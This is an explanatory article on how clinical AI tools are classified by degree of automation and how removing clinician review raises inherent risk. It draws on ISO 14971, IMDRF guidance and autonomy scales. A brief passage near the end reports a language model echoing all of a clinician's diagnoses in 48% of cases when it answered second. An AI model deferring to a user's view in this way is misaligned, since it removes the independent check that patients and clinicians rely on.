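# Dividing clinical decisions between clinicians and AI: how automation changes the risk of medical software

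## What is task allocation in clinical decision support, and what is inherent risk?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians or patients information or advice about a particular patient to inform a health decision. The first systems date back more than forty years. By 2017, over 90% of US hospitals and 80% of US clinics had electronic health records with some decision support, according to PSNet's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer on the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

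A drug-interaction alert is about the simplest example of CDS. Suppose a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The program compares the new drug with the patient's medication list, finds the pair in a table of known interactions and displays a warning, because taking both raises the chance of serious bleeding. The doctor then cancels the order, changes it or overrides the warning. The rule behind this alert was written by hand, as in most older CDS. Newer systems often use machine learning, in which a computer derives patterns from large numbers of examples.

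Even this modest help has had mixed results. PSNet reports that order-entry systems with built-in checks reliably prevent prescribing errors but do little about later mistakes, such as a nurse's error in giving the drug, so they may not reduce the total number of patients injured by drugs. Too many warnings also tire clinicians until the warnings lose their effect, a problem called alert fatigue.

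A much more advanced example is an AI agent that prepares orders. An agent here is a program that runs on a large language model, plans a series of steps and calls other software to carry them out. *MedAgentBench* (2025), a set of tests for such agents in a simulated record system, describes the typical workflow. A clinician states a task in plain words. The agent interprets it, plans the calls it needs and sends them to the records server to look up or change data. It then returns a summary of what it did. Some test tasks are simple lookups, such as finding a patient's latest magnesium level. Others are conditional, such as checking the last HbA1c result (a blood test for long-term sugar control) and ordering a new test if that result is more than a year old.

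*CAREAgent* (2026) trains an agent to write clinical orders. Each medication order has a drug name, a rationale, a frequency, a number of days, a dose and a route, such as by mouth or into a vein. An agent can get any one of these wrong even when the rest are right.

Such products have reached the clinic. Epic, the leading US vendor of hospital record systems, has released AI Charting, which listens to a visit, drafts the clinician's note and queues up orders from the conversation. MedTech Dive reported that clinicians must review both the notes and the orders before anything goes through. Oracle Health, a rival vendor, has an agent that drafts orders for a physician to approve, drawing on the patient's earlier orders and the physician's favourites, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*. On 3 August 2026, according to Epic, four clinicians at Ochsner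 Health in Louisiana became the first to use its Ergo Visit, which combines several such tools in one appointment. One of them, a physician assistant, said that it drafted medication orders during a post-surgical visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ochsner becomes 1st health system to use Epic's Ergo Visit*. A vendor's pilot with four users is too small to show anything about safety.

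All these products require a clinician to review the software's work before it takes effect. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey of medical language models, calls this arrangement "draft-and-queue" and allows the agent to prepare orders, messages and referrals for review. The review requirement is a design choice that a vendor or hospital could change.

Much of this software counts as medical device software, meaning software that meets a jurisdiction's legal definition of a medical device, alone or as part of hardware. Some CDS falls outside that definition, and some medical device software, such as the code inside an infusion pump, does not advise anyone. The definitions differ between countries, but they tend to depend on what the manufacturer intends the product for, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The International Medical Device Regulators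 Forum's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different settings. For example, a scan-reading program for hospital radiologists would become a different device if its maker offered it to a rural clinic that has no radiologist.

### Four stages of a decision

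Task allocation is the division of the steps of a decision between people and software. The usual list of steps comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), a paper from human-factors engineering, the field that studies how people work with machines. The paper starts from four stages of human information processing: a person takes in information, works out what it means, decides what to do and does it. The corresponding machine functions are information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. The model is a simplification, and clinicians often return to earlier steps, as when a puzzling scan leads to a second one.

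A 70-year-old man who arrives at an emergency department with a drooping face and a weak right arm may be having a stroke. Most strokes come from a clot that blocks an artery in the brain, and a smaller share come from a burst blood vessel. The two can look alike at the bedside, but a drug that dissolves clots can save brain tissue if the cause is a clot and can kill the patient if it is a burst vessel.

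Information acquisition comes first. A nurse asks when the symptoms began, somebody finds out which drugs the man takes, and a radiographer runs a CT scan of his head, which nobody interprets at this stage. Software can do part of this work by pulling the medication list from the record, removing noise from the images or sending them to the specialist on call.

Interpreting the scan is information analysis. A radiologist looks for blood, and then for a blocked artery. A program can look for the same things and mark a suspicious area, or estimate how much tissue has already died. Some programs also move a suspicious scan to the top of the radiologist's reading list. These are a little hard to classify because they only interpret the scan when it comes to the patient's treatment, but they decide the order in which the radiologist reads the scans.

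Suppose the scan shows a blocked artery and no bleeding. The neurologist now has to choose a treatment, which is decision selection. The options are to give the clot-dissolving drug, to send the man for a procedure that pulls the clot out, to do both, or to do neither. The choice depends on how long ago the symptoms started, whether he takes a blood thinner or has had recent surgery, and what he and his family want. A program could list the options with the case for each, recommend one, or choose one without asking the neurologist.

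Action implementation turns the choice into treatment. A doctor writes the order, a pharmacist or nurse prepares the drug, and a nurse starts the infusion. An agent could draft the order and wait for a signature, or place it directly. Software in the pump can control the flow.

The software's share of the work can differ from stage to stage. A hospital could let a program read the scan and leave the treatment entirely to the neurologist, or do the reverse. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) recommends choosing the form of automation separately for each activity, from data acquisition to the final action. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, a framework for hospitals, divides the work into smaller units, such as summarising a chart, reviewing medications or setting triage priorities. For each unit, the hospital specifies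 who may act on the AI's output and who must supervise, so the allocation covers authority as well as labour. The degree of automation, meaning how much of the overall work the software does, rises as the software takes on later stages and as it acts more independently within a stage.

The stages also help locate an error. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents that read records and place orders, includes a failed run by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The patient was a 69-year-old woman with secondary adrenal insufficiency, in which the adrenal glands make too little cortisol because the pituitary gland does not signal them properly. The glands still make aldosterone, the hormone that regulates salt and water. The agent retrieved the relevant records but took a raised level of renin, a kidney enzyme, as proof of primary adrenal insufficiency, a disease of the adrenal glands themselves.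 It therefore recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces aldosterone, although she did not lack that hormone. The drug can raise blood pressure and overload the body with fluid. The agent also named a referral but never ordered it.

In the model's terms, acquisition succeeded, analysis failed, the decision followed from the failed analysis, and one action was missing. The benchmark's makers chose this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. A supervisor who checked only whether the agent had opened the right parts of the chart would have missed the errors.

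### Hazard, harm and risk

The terms for what can go wrong come from ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the international standard known as ISO 14971. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

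In the stroke case, the hazard could be incorrect information, such as a program's report of no bleeding on a scan that shows some. The report alone harms nobody. The hazardous situation begins when the team relies on it and prepares to treat the man for a clot. Harm occurs if he receives the drug and the bleeding spreads. A radiologist who looks at the scan in time can catch the error and prevent the harm.

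Hazards of this sort are typical of software. Most CDS can injure a patient only through what somebody does, or fails to do, because of its output. IMDRF calls these information-related hazards and gives delayed, inappropriate and erroneous information as examples. It makes an exception for software that acts on the body without a user in between, for instance by controlling the delivery of a substance to the patient. An order-writing agent gets closer to that exception as people are removed from the steps between its output and the infusion.

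Because risk combines probability and severity, a rare but severe harm can be hard to rank against a common but minor one. Manufacturers often use a chart to compare them. Van Vroonhoven's example, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, has five levels of probability, from improbable to frequent, and four of severity, from minor to fatal. Each cell marks the risk as negligible, unacceptable or in need of further study. Van Vroonhoven, who led the working group behind the standard, warns that a chart cannot be the only test of whether a risk is acceptable, because that also depends on regulations and other standards.

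For a program that reads scans, part of the probability comes from two measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the program correctly flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly clears. At a sensitivity of 95% for bleeding, a program misses five bleeds in every hundred, and at a specificity of 90% it raises a false alarm on ten of every hundred scans that show no bleed. Developers can usually raise one measure by lowering the other. A missed bleed is far worse here because it can lead to a lethal infusion, while a false alarm wastes time and may keep the patient from getting a treatment that would have worked.

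Inherent risk is the risk a system poses before its safeguards are taken into account. Stanford University's *Definition of Inherent Risk* describes it as the risk in the absence of any mitigation. The ISO standard calls a safeguard a risk control, meaning a measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm. Residual risk is what remains once the controls are in place. The word "inherent" can mislead because the standard's introduction also uses it, more loosely, for the risk that stays with a device even after its maker has reduced it.

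Suppose a program calculates doses of alteplase, a clot-dissolving drug given to stroke patients at 0.9 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 90 milligrams. A man who weighs 70 kilograms should get 63 milligrams, but somebody enters his weight in pounds, 154, and the program returns 139. The chance of such an overdose, together with the harm it would do, is part of the inherent risk. The manufacturer then adds a control that blocks any dose above 90 milligrams. The man could still get as much as 90 milligrams, which is 27 too many. A second control, in which a nurse compares the entered weight with the reading on the bed scale, would stop most of these errors but probably not all. The risk that remains with both controls in place is the residual risk.

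IMDRF advises regulators and manufacturers to sort medical device software by its risk before controls rather than by its residual risk. One good reason is that a product should not get lighter scrutiny because of safeguards that may not work.

The clinician's signature is harder to classify, because it could be either a risk control or part of the device's design. In case-by-case review, a clinician checks and approves each output before it affects the patient. If that review is a risk control, the inherent risk of an order-writing agent is the risk it would pose if its draft orders took effect without review. But IMDRF lists degree of autonomy among the features of the device itself, before any controls. On that view, a program that only advises is a different product from one that acts, and the clinician's review is part of the design. Either way, how much the review protects patients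 depends on how well clinicians check the outputs.

A higher inherent risk does not necessarily leave patients worse off. A program that places the stroke order itself could save important minutes, and good controls could catch most of its mistakes. But the control has often been a person who read the scan and weighed the options before signing, and automation removes some of that work. How does risk change as software takes over more of these steps, and can people still oversee the software?

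## How is the degree of automation measured?

To judge whether risk rises with automation, one needs a way to compare how automated two systems are. The degree of automation depends on which of the four stages of a decision the software handles and how independently it works there. Thomas Sheridan, who co-developed the four-stage model, had described levels of independence with William Verplank in 1978. At a low level, the computer offers a person a selection of options. At a higher level, it picks one and may carry it out unless the person vetoes it. At the highest level, it decides and acts without consulting anyone.

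The degree of automation combines stage and level. In the stroke case, a program that picks a treatment is more automated than one that lists the options, because it does more at the same stage. A program that suggests a treatment for the neurologist to accept is also more automated than one that suggests a scan reading for the radiologist to accept, because choosing a treatment comes later in the decision.

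The result is an ordinal ranking, which orders systems by degree of automation but does not measure how much they differ. It therefore cannot show that one system is twice as automated as another.

Some pairs of systems can't be ranked by degree of automation. Let s be the stage a system reaches and l its level of independence at that stage. System B is more automated than system A if both s and l are at least as high for B as for A, and at least one is higher. Suppose A measures the volume of dead brain tissue and enters the figure in the record with nobody checking it, while B suggests a treatment and waits for the neurologist. A might score s = 2 and l = 3, and B might score s = 3 and l = 1. B reaches a higher stage but A is more independent, so ranking them would require a rule for weighing stages against levels. There is no accepted rule, and it may not be possible to find one.

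Experimenters can avoid such pairs by choosing which systems to compare, but hospitals and regulators have to deal with whatever products exist. They mostly use scales that reduce the two dimensions to a single list. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to describe AI agents, explains that a scale of autonomy can be based on how well the agent performs tasks, on the agent's role towards the user, or on the user's role towards the agent. The clinical scales below are all based on what remains for the clinician to do, but they cover different parts of the clinician's job.

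### Three clinical scales

One scale comes from a research group that includes David Lyell and Farah Magrabi. Fernando, Lyell and colleagues (2025), in *Role of AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, applied it to recent US devices. The Lyell scale has three classes:

- **Assistive.** The clinician and the device do overlapping work, and the clinician has to confirm or approve what the device provides.
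- **Autonomous information.** The device contributes something of its own, such as a measurement of how well the heart pumps, and the clinician uses it to make a decision.
- **Autonomous decision.** The device provides the decision for the clinical task, and either the clinician or the device then acts on it.

"Autonomous" here means only that nobody has to repeat or approve the device's part of the work; it does not mean that the device has to act on the patient.

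IMDRF, the regulators' forum, treats autonomy as a spectrum and describes four degrees of it:

- **Non-autonomous.** The user considers the output while making a decision or choosing an action.
- **Supervised.** The output can affect care without the user's approval, but a user watches over the device and can intervene or stop it.
- **Conditionally autonomous.** The output affects care without a user in the loop, but only in some cases. IMDRF's example is software that filters out normal findings by itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician.
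- **Autonomous.** The output affects the next clinical action or decision without any user intervention.

Manufacturers may use other terms if they convey the same information. One common set, shown in a diagram by the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), distinguishes a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. These correspond roughly to non-autonomous, supervised and autonomous. The diagram has no separate category for software that acts alone in some cases and asks for help in others.

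The newest scale is meant for software that can prepare orders, message patients and start workflows with several steps. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels:

- **A0:** informational support
- **A1:** advisory decision support
- **A2:** human-confirmed execution
- **A3:** bounded delegated action
- **A4:** adaptive autonomous management

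The level depends mainly on who has the authority to execute an action and whether a person authorises it for the particular patient. A program that advises the neurologist to give alteplase, the clot-dissolving drug, is at A1. If the program also fills in the order so that it is ready to run, it crosses what Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary and reaches A2, where a clinician must give explicit, informed authorisation before the software releases the order. If the program may send the order itself, within limits that the hospital set in advance and without anyone authorising that particular order at the time, it crosses the delegation boundary and reaches A3.

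Epic's and Oracle Health's order-drafting tools, which wait for a clinician's approval, fit A2. Liu and Liu don't treat the higher levels as a goal, and they say A1 or A2 may remain the right choice for a given task.

They also assign a level to each pairing of task and action in a particular workflow, rather than to the whole product. An agent that drafts drug orders for signature but reschedules routine blood tests by itself would be at A2 for the orders and A3 for the tests. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, also classifies functions separately, arguing that risk arises through specific clinical actions. Software that plans the stages of a tooth-straightening treatment and software that prepares bone for surgery could be equally autonomous, but the surgery is much harder to undo.

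### The same products on all three scales

Two kinds of product illustrate the differences. A mammography marker highlights suspicious areas on a breast scan while the radiologist reads it, and the radiologist confirms or dismisses each mark. A stroke triage alert checks a brain scan as it arrives. If it finds signs of a blocked artery, it notifies a specialist or moves the scan up the reading list. A clinician still reads the scan before anyone treats the patient.

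Software that clears normal X-rays goes further by reporting them as normal without a radiologist's reading and leaving the rest to the radiologist. Oxipit's ChestLink is one such product. *Beyond autonomy* (2026) describes it as CE-verified, meaning that it has the conformity mark needed for sale in the European Union.

| Product | Lyell scale | IMDRF | Liu and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography marker | Assistive | Non-autonomous | A1 |
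| Stroke triage alert | Autonomous decision | Supervised for the reading order, non-autonomous for treatment | A3 for the reading order, A1 for treatment |
| Software that clears normal X-rays | Autonomous decision | Conditionally autonomous | A3 for the X-rays it clears, A1 for the rest |

Lyell's group has classified markers and triage alerts, and the X-ray software matches an IMDRF example. The other classifications are based on the published definitions, and some are debatable. A mark on a mammogram could be considered plain information, which would make it A0. The stroke alert is A3 only if moving a scan up a list counts as a clinical action.

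The marker has little autonomy on all of the scales. The stroke alert's rating varies because the scales define the automated task differently. On the Lyell scale the task is triage, and the device does all of it without anyone's approval, so it is in the top class. If the task is choosing a treatment, the alert doesn't make any of the decisions.

The top Lyell class therefore contains both an alert that changes when a radiologist looks at a scan and software that determines whether a radiologist looks at all. If the alert misses a stroke, a radiologist still reads the scan in its usual turn. If the X-ray software wrongly clears a tumour, there may be no later reading to find it. The degree of autonomy alone does not show this difference, though IMDRF can express it through separate features of the device, the timing of the output and its role in the clinical task.

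The X-ray software is hard to classify because it acts alone on some cases and supports clinicians on the others. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) argues for this arrangement. The Lyell scale gives such a product one class, IMDRF has a class made for it, and Liu and Liu's method gives it two levels. None of the three reflects how often the software acts alone, so a program that clears 5% of X-rays gets the same rating as one that clears half of them. They don't consider accuracy either, so ChestLink's reported sensitivity of 99.9% doesn't affect its rating.

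A program that recommends a drug and an agent that drafts the complete order for signature are both assistive on the Lyell scale and non-autonomous on IMDRF's. Only Liu and Liu separate them. The distinction seems useful because a finished order needs only one click to take effect, while a recommendation still requires someone to write the order.

Scales also use the same terms to mean different things, which adds to the confusion. For Shujaat, "conditional autonomy" is Level 3 of the dental scale and includes robots that help place an implant along a path the dentist has approved, while the dentist watches and can interrupt. IMDRF would call that supervised. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, define Level 3 as fully autonomous operation, which they say no current system fully achieves.

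Even "assistive" has more than one meaning, so a level or label means little unless the scale is given with it. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* explains the American Medical Association's taxonomy for billing codes, in which an assistive service only detects relevant data and leaves all the analysis to the physician. A program that measures a brain structure and requires a doctor's confirmation would be assistive by the definition Lyell's group uses, but not by the one in the billing codes.

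### Authority and influence

These scales mostly describe who is formally entitled to make a decision or release an action, which is separate from how much the software influences the decision. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* distinguishes decision support from "effective decision influence", in which the output affects which options clinicians consider, how they rank them, or whether they regard a patient as eligible for an operation. A nominally advisory recommendation can have this influence if clinicians routinely defer to it or if the institution makes it hard to deviate from it.

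If a hospital requires a written justification and a second signature whenever a neurologist departs from the program's recommendation, few neurologists will depart from it at three in the morning unless they are very sure. The program is still non-autonomous and at A1, but in practice it now makes many of the decisions. Conversely, a triage alert can reorder a reading list without permission, but this hardly matters if the list has only two scans.

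Authority is fairly easy to establish from a product's instructions and settings. Influence is harder to establish because it depends on behaviour, and a high rate of agreement doesn't prove it. If neurologists accept 98 of 100 recommendations, they may be deferring to the program, or the recommendations may be good. A researcher could ask them to record a decision before they see each recommendation and another afterwards. If 12 of 100 decisions changed, that would be a rough measure of the program's influence. This method would miss any earlier influence, such as the software selecting which parts of the record the neurologists read.

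The gap also matters in law. European device rules distinguish software that informs a clinical decision from software that drives it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this distinction rests on the software's intended purpose, while its actual influence depends on how clinicians behave. Liu and Liu record decision influence, but they use it to describe a system, not to set its level.

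A draft law in Utah classifies AI systems partly by how clinicians review their output. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the draft of 24 November 2026 defines a system as "integrated autonomous" if it diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. To count as meaningful, the review has to come from a licensed provider who assesses that particular output for that particular patient before the patient receives it. An agent could therefore count as autonomous if a doctor signs its orders without reading them.

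This is closer to what matters for patients, but the same product could be in one class with a careful doctor and in another with a hurried one, and a regulator would have trouble knowing which in advance. Liu and Liu's classification has a milder version of this problem, because A2 requires informed authorisation, and a doctor who signs without reading has not really given it.

### Where authorised devices stand

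Lyell's group first used its scale on 49 machine-learning devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by February 2020. It classed 23 as assistive, 12 as autonomous information and 14 as autonomous decision. Most of the autonomous decision devices were triage programs. An exception was IDx-DR, which checks people with diabetes for eye disease in primary care so that clinics can decide whom to refer to a specialist. Only two of the 49 devices reached the stage of action implementation, and neither delivered treatment. One captured an ultrasound image automatically once the quality was good enough, and the other adjusted an X-ray beam to reduce radiation exposure.

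Two researchers rated each device independently. Their agreement was measured with an intraclass correlation coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean hardly any. The coefficient was 0.97 for autonomy (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 0.98) but only 0.70 for the stage of automation (0.53 to 0.82).

Stages may be harder to rate because the rating depends on which task is being considered. The group counted a device's mark on a mammogram as decision selection, since the device has in effect decided that cancer may be present. If the task is choosing a treatment, the same mark is information analysis.

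The near-perfect agreement on autonomy shows that the raters applied the scale consistently, but not that the classes match what happens in clinics, because both raters worked from FDA approval documents. Programs that measure something on a scan ended up in both the assistive and the autonomous information classes, largely because only some approvals limited how far clinicians could rely on the result. Liu and Liu's scale has not yet been tested for agreement between raters, and they call for independent tests.

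The later analysis covers 104 devices from May 2021 to April 2023. *Role of AI in Clinical Decision-Making* classes 52% as assistive, 27% as autonomous information and 21% as autonomous decision. The autonomous decision share was 29% in the earlier group, but with samples this small the drop could be due to chance. There is no sign of a move towards autonomy up to the spring of 2023. The paper interprets the large assistive share as caution about AI. The regulatory route may also have contributed, since 103 of the 104 devices were cleared by showing substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, which could favour familiar roles.

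Both analyses are now old for this field, and together they cover 153 devices. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* puts the total at about 1,600, so the two analyses rated fewer than one in ten. Larger surveys have classified devices in other ways. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) grouped 1,016 authorisations by clinical and technical features and found that taking measurements from images was still the most common use, though its share had recently declined. For surgical robots, *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* reports that most FDA-cleared systems remain at Level 1 of a robotics scale, where the surgeon chooses, performs and monitors every movement.

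Registered trials give some idea of what may come next, but the counts are uncertain. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyses 8,532 studies and places 184 of them, about 2%, at its Level 4, which covers AI that adapts or runs in a closed loop. Only six studies had a separate label for semi-autonomous clinical operation, though that label required the same kind of AI. The paper attributes the difference to inconsistent free-text labels in the source data and treats 184 as the more reliable figure.

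As of June 2026, the FDA had cleared no AI service that prescribes without a clinician, according to *The Clinician's Veto* (2026). Utah, however, has let an AI system renew prescriptions, so a count of FDA-authorised devices can miss some of the most autonomous software in use.

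## Why does more automation raise risk before safeguards are counted?

An AI system that renews prescriptions by itself and one that drafts renewals for a doctor to sign could run on the same model and make the same mistakes. But the doctor may notice a wrong dose in a draft, while nobody looks at an automatic renewal before the pharmacy fills it.

IMDRF's 2025 document on medical software describes a method for assessing such differences before counting safeguards. An assessor takes one feature of the device at a time, asks why it matters for the intended use, and lists the hazardous situations that could follow from deliberate design choices or from failures. For autonomy, the assessor asks whether a user is in the loop and whether that user is a health professional. Questions less directly related to autonomy include whether the user has enough time to review the basis for the output,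 whether the output is the only information needed for the next action, and whether the software creates a single point of failure.

Since most software can hurt patients only through information, IMDRF also defines harm broadly enough to include a loss of effectiveness. A bias in a decision system therefore counts as harmful even if no injured patient can be identified. The method doesn't produce a score or a legal class, and Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025) note in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* that IMDRF does not want it used as a checklist.

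### Why assessors assume that the software will fail

The hard part of estimating software risk is estimating the probability of harm. For a pump motor, an engineer can run a hundred pumps for a year and count how many motors burn out. But a programming error, unlike wear, is present in every copy of the program and causes a failure whenever a particular input triggers it. Software that hasn't failed may simply not have received that input yet.

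IMDRF reports that there is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability of software failure. It suggests setting that probability to 1 and, where possible, estimating the probability of harm from other factors. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) suggests the same for some cases, on the grounds that an unrealistically low figure distorts the whole evaluation and can lead the manufacturer to choose the wrong controls.

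For the alteplase calculator, a probability of 1 means the assessor assumes that the program will return a wrong dose at some point, not that every dose is wrong. The assessor then asks how likely a wrong dose is to reach a patient and how much harm it would do.

This rule is crude for machine learning because it does not take measured error rates into account. A manufacturer can run a scan-reading program on thousands of past scans and measure how often it misses a bleed. However, that measurement only holds for scanners and patients like those in the test. Neither organisation makes the rule compulsory.

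### From a wrong output to an injury

For CDS to injure a patient, the software has to produce a wrong output, everyone has to fail to intercept it, and the uncorrected error has to do damage. The probability of harm for one patient is therefore:

P(harm) = P(wrong output) × P(no interception, given a wrong output) × P(injury, given no interception)

Automation does not necessarily change the probability of a wrong output. If a program misses 5% of strokes when it shows its readings to a radiologist, it will also miss 5% when it files the readings by itself. The probability can rise when software takes on later stages, because each added step is another chance for error. If an agent gets each of the six fields in a medication order right 99% of the time, and the errors are unrelated, about 6% of its orders will contain at least one error. A more accurate model could offset this increase.

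Greater autonomy raises risk mainly by making errors less likely to be caught before they harm the patient. When a radiologist reads every scan, they can compare the software's output with the image and catch a mistake. Without that reading, the next person with a chance to catch it might be a nurse who notices that the patient is getting worse. Automation can also limit the time available to catch an error. A draft order for an infusion waits until the doctor signs it. Under supervised automation, the order takes effect unless someone stops it, so the supervisor has to spot the problem before the infusion starts. A supervisor who is busy with another patient may not notice in time.

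The probability of injury depends mostly on the disease and the action. A blocked artery in the brain can disable someone within hours, while there is usually time for a later test to find a missed case of prediabetes.

If the assessor sets the probability of a wrong output to 1, only the probabilities of interception and injury are left to estimate. Automation need not change the probability of a wrong output, but it has its largest effect on the probability of interception, which is still counted. A highly autonomous product can therefore look risky under IMDRF's method even if its manufacturer has shown that it is very accurate.

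The formula covers one patient, but a single fault can affect many. A neurologist who misremembers a dosing rule endangers their own patients, whereas a faulty update can affect every hospital that runs the program. IMDRF counts how quickly software can scale up as a factor in its risk. It also distinguishes changes that apply to one patient from those that apply to a clinic, a country or several countries.

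An advisory program can be as widely used as an autonomous one, but clinicians who correct its mistakes also reveal that something is wrong with it. Suppose a program reads 1,000 stroke scans a week across forty hospitals, and a bad update adds ten missed strokes a week. If clinicians catch eight of the ten, two patients go untreated that week, and the sudden run of corrections leads the vendor to withdraw the update after one week. If nobody reviews the readings, ten patients a week go untreated, and it takes six weeks for anyone to notice the bad outcomes. Without review, 60 patients go untreated instead of 2, because five times as many are harmed each week and the problem lasts six times as long.

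However, once the vendor knows about the fault, it can correct every copy at once, which nobody can do with the neurologists in forty departments.

### When software becomes a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose failure is enough by itself to cause the harm. IMDRF gives the example of software that relieves pain. Cancer patients on chemotherapy might use it alongside prescribed painkillers, while osteoarthritis patients might use it because they cannot take other pain relief. If the software doesn't work, the cancer patients still have their painkillers, but the osteoarthritis patients have no other pain relief. The risk could therefore be higher for the osteoarthritis patients, even though the software does much the same thing for both groups.

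The document's longest example is more relevant to autonomy. A program searches health records for adults with prediabetes and shows clinicians only the patients whose estimated likelihood of developing diabetes is above a threshold. Clinicians decide what to do about those patients but are not told about the rest. If the program wrongly places a patient below the threshold, clinicians may make no decision about that patient. IMDRF nevertheless concludes that the program is not a single point of failure, because routine primary care produces other data that could reveal the condition. It expects none of the risks to have a notably high impact, because prediabetes isn't urgent and an error is unlikely to cause irreversible harm.

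That seems reasonable for prediabetes, but it assumes that somebody looks at the other data. The program replaces a manual review of the record, and clinicians may look less carefully if they believe that software is already checking it. The conclusion also depends heavily on the disease. A program that shows neurologists only the brain scans it flags as suspicious would have the same design and the same autonomy, but a stroke patient it missed would need treatment within hours and could not wait for a routine visit next year.

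None of IMDRF's paired examples changes only a product's autonomy. The closest is a program that highlights trends from a wearable heart monitor, either only for patients with heart failure or for both the patients and their clinicians. Clinicians are trained to interpret the trends, which may make some hazards less likely. But the software then has to inform two kinds of user, and IMDRF cautions that a trained user does not always lower the risk. The link between autonomy and inherent risk therefore rests on the argument that people can intercept the software's errors, and no worked comparison supports it.

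### An invented stroke example

An invented example helps compare the possible arrangements. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with a stroke. Clinicians working alone miss 200 of them, and an AI program working alone misses 50. If clinicians review every AI reading, the number of missed strokes depends on their catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that they detect and correct.

| Arrangement | Catch rate | Missed strokes per 1,000 |
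|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | – | 200 |
| AI with no review | 0% | 50 |
| AI, reviewed by clinicians who rely on it | 40% | 30 |
| AI, reviewed by clinicians who judge independently | 80% | 10 |

The AI makes the same 50 errors in all three rows that include it. Removing the independent review raises missed strokes from 10 to 50, and removing the weaker review raises them from 30 to 50. The risk that automation adds therefore depends on how good the removed review was at catching errors.

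Review can also do harm, because a clinician may overrule the AI when it is right, and the table leaves this out. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) studies programs that mark suspicious areas on mammograms. Its model allows for this harm by separating the reader's misses when the program succeeds from those when it fails.

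In the stroke example, the AI finds 950 strokes. If the independent reviewers wrongly overrule 2% of those, they add 19 misses, bringing the total to 29. If they wrongly overrule more than about 4%, the hospital would miss fewer strokes without review. The example leaves out patients without a stroke, some of whom would get unnecessary treatment because of false alarms.

### What the independence assumption does

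The figure of 10 comes from multiplying two miss rates. The AI misses 5% of strokes and clinicians miss 20%, so if their misses are unrelated, both miss 1%, or 10 in 1,000. Strigini and colleagues give a more general formula for a person and a machine that examine the same cases separately:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for the machine also tend to be hard for the person, negative if each does well where the other does badly, and zero if their misses are independent.

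Independence can fail even if the clinicians never see the AI's answer, because some scans are harder for both to read. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 patients have only faint signs of a stroke. Clinicians miss 100 of these and another 100 among the 800 clear cases. The AI misses 40 of the faint cases and 10 of the clear ones. Clinicians still miss 200 in total and the AI still misses 50. But clinicians now catch only half of the 40 faint cases the AI misses and seven-eighths of the 10 clear ones, so about 21 strokes get past both, instead of 10.

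*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 software experiment that found the same pattern. Programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and each version went through a million tests. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. There is similar evidence from breast screening, where lesions that are difficult for radiologists also tend to be difficult for AI.

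The clinician and the AI become even less independent when one sees the other's output. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) describes the usual assumption, that neither has access to the other's output, as idealised. It doesn't hold in case-by-case review, where the clinician's job is to look at the AI's output. A clinician who defers to that output is no longer providing a second opinion. The clinician can also influence the AI. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a trial in which a language model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases if it answered second, compared with 3% if it answered first.

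People may not notice that they have lost the benefit of a second opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a mistake called correlation neglect, in which a person treats agreement between two sources as independent confirmation even though their information overlaps. For example, if a neurologist and a program both find nothing abnormal in the same blurred scan, the neurologist may be more reassured by the agreement than they should be.

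A hospital could test whether clinicians' errors are independent of the model's before it relies on that assumption. Amoei and colleagues propose that clinicians and the model judge the same cases separately, so that the hospital can count how often both are wrong. In their invented audit of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong on 9.5% and the model on 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many.

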